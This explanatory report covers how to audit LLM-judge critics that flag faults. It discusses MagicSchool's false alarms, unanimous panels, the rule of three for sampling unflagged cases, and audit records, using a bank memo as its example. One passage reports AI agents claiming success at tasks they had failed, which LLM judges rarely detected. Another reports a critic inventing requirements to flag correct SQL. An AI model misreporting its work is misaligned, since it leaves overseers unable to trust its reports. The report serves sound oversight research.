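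Over six months, the critics made 2.5 million checks and reported 140,000 failures. A second LLM judge corroborated 6% of these reports. This is strong evidence that the reports were unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the other 94% were false, because the second judge could have missed real failures. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a human review of 25 apparent false alarms found none that were definitely false, and 22 had identified a real error other than the planted one.

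When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy critic, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to confirm that the drop came from the measurement rather than the answers. A bank can guard against this problem by rerunning the critic on a fixed set of memos before it concludes from a jump in escalations that its loans have changed.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes across 21 critics:

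- **Unanimous panels.** Most critics now judge an answer up to three, four or five times with the same model. The flag reaches the main queue only if every run fails the answer. The system records split decisions as "minority reports" with lower priority.
- **A model for each critic.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled most questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 most checks of structure and mathematics.
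- **Softer rubrics.** Many rubrics now require a fault to be unambiguous, or to dominate the answer. Three phrases of praise in a short span used to count as excessive. The new rubric asks for at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching.

On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of confirmed true flags rose from 24 to 43. This raised precision from 0.6% to 48.9%. The team made the changes together, so their separate effects are uncertain. In an early trial, panels alone cut flags by about 40% for three of the critics. Based on the team's logs, the rubrics appear to have accounted for most of the improvement.

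The two precision figures are not fully comparable. The team used fixed rules and human judgement to label the 4,002 earlier flags, but read all 88 later ones by hand. If the rules dismissed some real faults, the 0.6% is too low, which might also help explain why a stricter system appears to find more true faults. The team also toughened some rubrics. Thirty of the 43 true flags were for malformed or cut-off answers, so the 48.9% is weak evidence of the precision of the critics that look for harm to students. The team tuned the critics on the same cases it used to measure them.

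The team wrote 570 synthetic severe failures to check that the final critics still caught them while flagging fewer problems overall. The critics caught all 570, but the team had dropped every borderline case, so the result doesn't show how well the critics catch moderate faults. Each critic was also tested on only 12 to 79 cases. Catching 12 out of 12 gives a 95% confidence interval for the catch rate that starts at 73.5%, so a critic with that record could still miss about a quarter of similar cases. For the critic tested on 79 cases, the interval starts at 95.4%.

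The team also did not measure precision on live traffic. Fox and colleagues found that operating rules set on constructed clinical notes did not carry over to real ones. One system's detection rate roughly doubled on the real notes, but its false-alarm rate rose 8.3-fold. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because nobody had a complete list of what the real notes left out.

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes a problem like MagicSchool's at another company, whose system turns questions into database queries. In a calibration set of 234 cases, 148 (63%) were correct queries that the production critic had flagged, often because it had invented a requirement. The set was not a random sample, so 63% is not the critic's overall false-alarm rate.

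### Fewer flags or fewer missed faults

A panel that flags a fault only when every run agrees catches clear faults more reliably than borderline ones. With five independent runs, the panel will flag a clear fault 95% of the time if each run catches it 99% of the time, but will flag a borderline fault only 33% of the time if each run catches it 80% of the time. Runs of one model tend to agree, so requiring unanimity probably misses fewer faults than in this example, but those it misses are still mostly borderline.

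Huang and Yang use the opposite rule and accept a proof only if it passes all five runs, because one missed error can ruin a proof, while a false alarm only leads to another revision. *Beyond Code Reasoning* (2026), on security audits of software, similarly lets its reviewing model dismiss a finding for only three reasons: nothing calls the code, no untrusted data can reach it, or the issue is outside the audit's scope. The designers tried two more reasons, but dropped them because they led the model to discard real findings and barely improved precision.

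The argument for fewer flags is that people run out of time, and a fault they never reach does as much harm as one the critic never raised. Before MagicSchool's changes, an analyst reading the test flags would have gone through about 167 for each true one, and two afterwards. Some software maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the models' 37,966 findings.

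The choice between the two policies can depend on costs. In the example of 10,000 reports, the second check discards 455 flags, of which 9.5 identify serious faults. The check saves money only if missing a serious fault costs less than about 48 reviews (455/9.5). If a committee review costs $400, missing a $10,000 fault costs as much as 25 reviews, so the second check is worthwhile. If a credit officer can do the review for $50, missing the same fault costs as much as 200 reviews, and the bank should send the officer all 590 flags.

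MagicSchool's choice looks reasonable on this basis, since its flags inform product changes and another system handles emergencies. Rohlfs and colleagues say unanimous panels would be wrong for front-line moderation. A bank that adopts unanimous panels should keep the split decisions, as MagicSchool does, and have someone read a sample of them.

### Sampling the cases nobody escalated

An audit of escalations can't find a fault that the critic missed. In the example, the critic passes 9,410 reports, of which five are seriously wrong. The bank doesn't know how many are seriously wrong and has to estimate the number by checking some of the passed reports.

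Suppose it checks 300 at random and finds no serious faults. When *n* checks find nothing, the binomial bound used for setting a threshold is, at 95% certainty, close to a simple formula called the rule of three:

Highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

For 300 checks, the limit is 1%, and 1% of 9,410 is about 94 reports. The critic caught 95 serious faults, so if it missed 94, its completeness is 50%. A clean sample of 300 therefore can't distinguish a critic that catches 95% of serious faults from one that catches half. It would also come up clean 85% of the time when five faulty reports remain. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites a 1983 medical article on this problem with an apt title, *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

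The limit also holds only if the people checking the sample notice every fault. If they caught only 39% of omissions, as people did in Park and colleagues' experiment, a clean sample of 300 would be consistent with about 240 missed omissions. Checkers should therefore work from the accounts and a list of what a memo must disclose before they read the critic's verdict.

Lawyers face the same problem when software sorts documents for a court case. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), many of them settled on a sample of 2,399 documents, which estimates elusion to within two percentage points. That margin is too wide for a bank whose base rate is 1%. A sample of that size would still be useful if it contained no missed reports, because the rule of three would then put an upper bound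 of about 12 on the total missed.

A bank can learn more from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily from groups where serious faults are more common. The 455 flags that the second check discarded contain 9.5 serious faults, a rate of 2.1%, compared with 0.05% among the reports that the critic passed. Split decisions and verdicts just above the confidence threshold are also worth sampling more heavily. The heavily sampled groups will distort the overall result unless the bank calculates a separate rate for each group before adding up the estimated totals.

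An audit also needs a random sample of the reports that raised no suspicion. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested LLM judges on AI agents that reported success at tasks they had failed. When the strongest judge could flag 10% of the cases, it caught 13% of these failures, barely more than random selection would. A simple detector based on the structure of the agents' actions caught 72% at the same flag rate, although half its flags were false alarms. Running a different kind of simple check on the cases a judge passed can therefore find faults that another LLM would miss.

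### The audit record

A useful record lets someone else repeat the four checks without starting again. Quoting the evidence saves the most time. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that people could dismiss most of the unconfirmed findings in its audits at a glance because each one cited its evidence, and that sorting them took less than an hour per benchmark. Anthropic's public ledger of vulnerabilities shows the model's severity rating beside the outside firm's, which makes inflated ratings easy to count. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding before releasing the details, so that readers can check that the two match.

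The record should keep the result of the review apart from the judgement on the escalation. For the fuel complaint, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence quoted | Memo: "Fuel costs are assumed to be unchanged." Accounts: price fixed for 80% of next year's fuel |
| Severity | Critic: critical. Second check: minor, since a breach needs an 87.5% rise in the price of the rest |
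| Confidence | Stated: 92%. Earlier findings at this level that proved critical: 38 of 100. After reading the accounts: about 1% |
| Costs | Review $400, missed critical fault $10,000, break-even probability 4% |
| Critic | Model version, prompt and date |
| Outcome of the review | Analyst added an explanation; recommendation unchanged |
| Audit judgement | Real gap, inflated severity, unjustified escalation |
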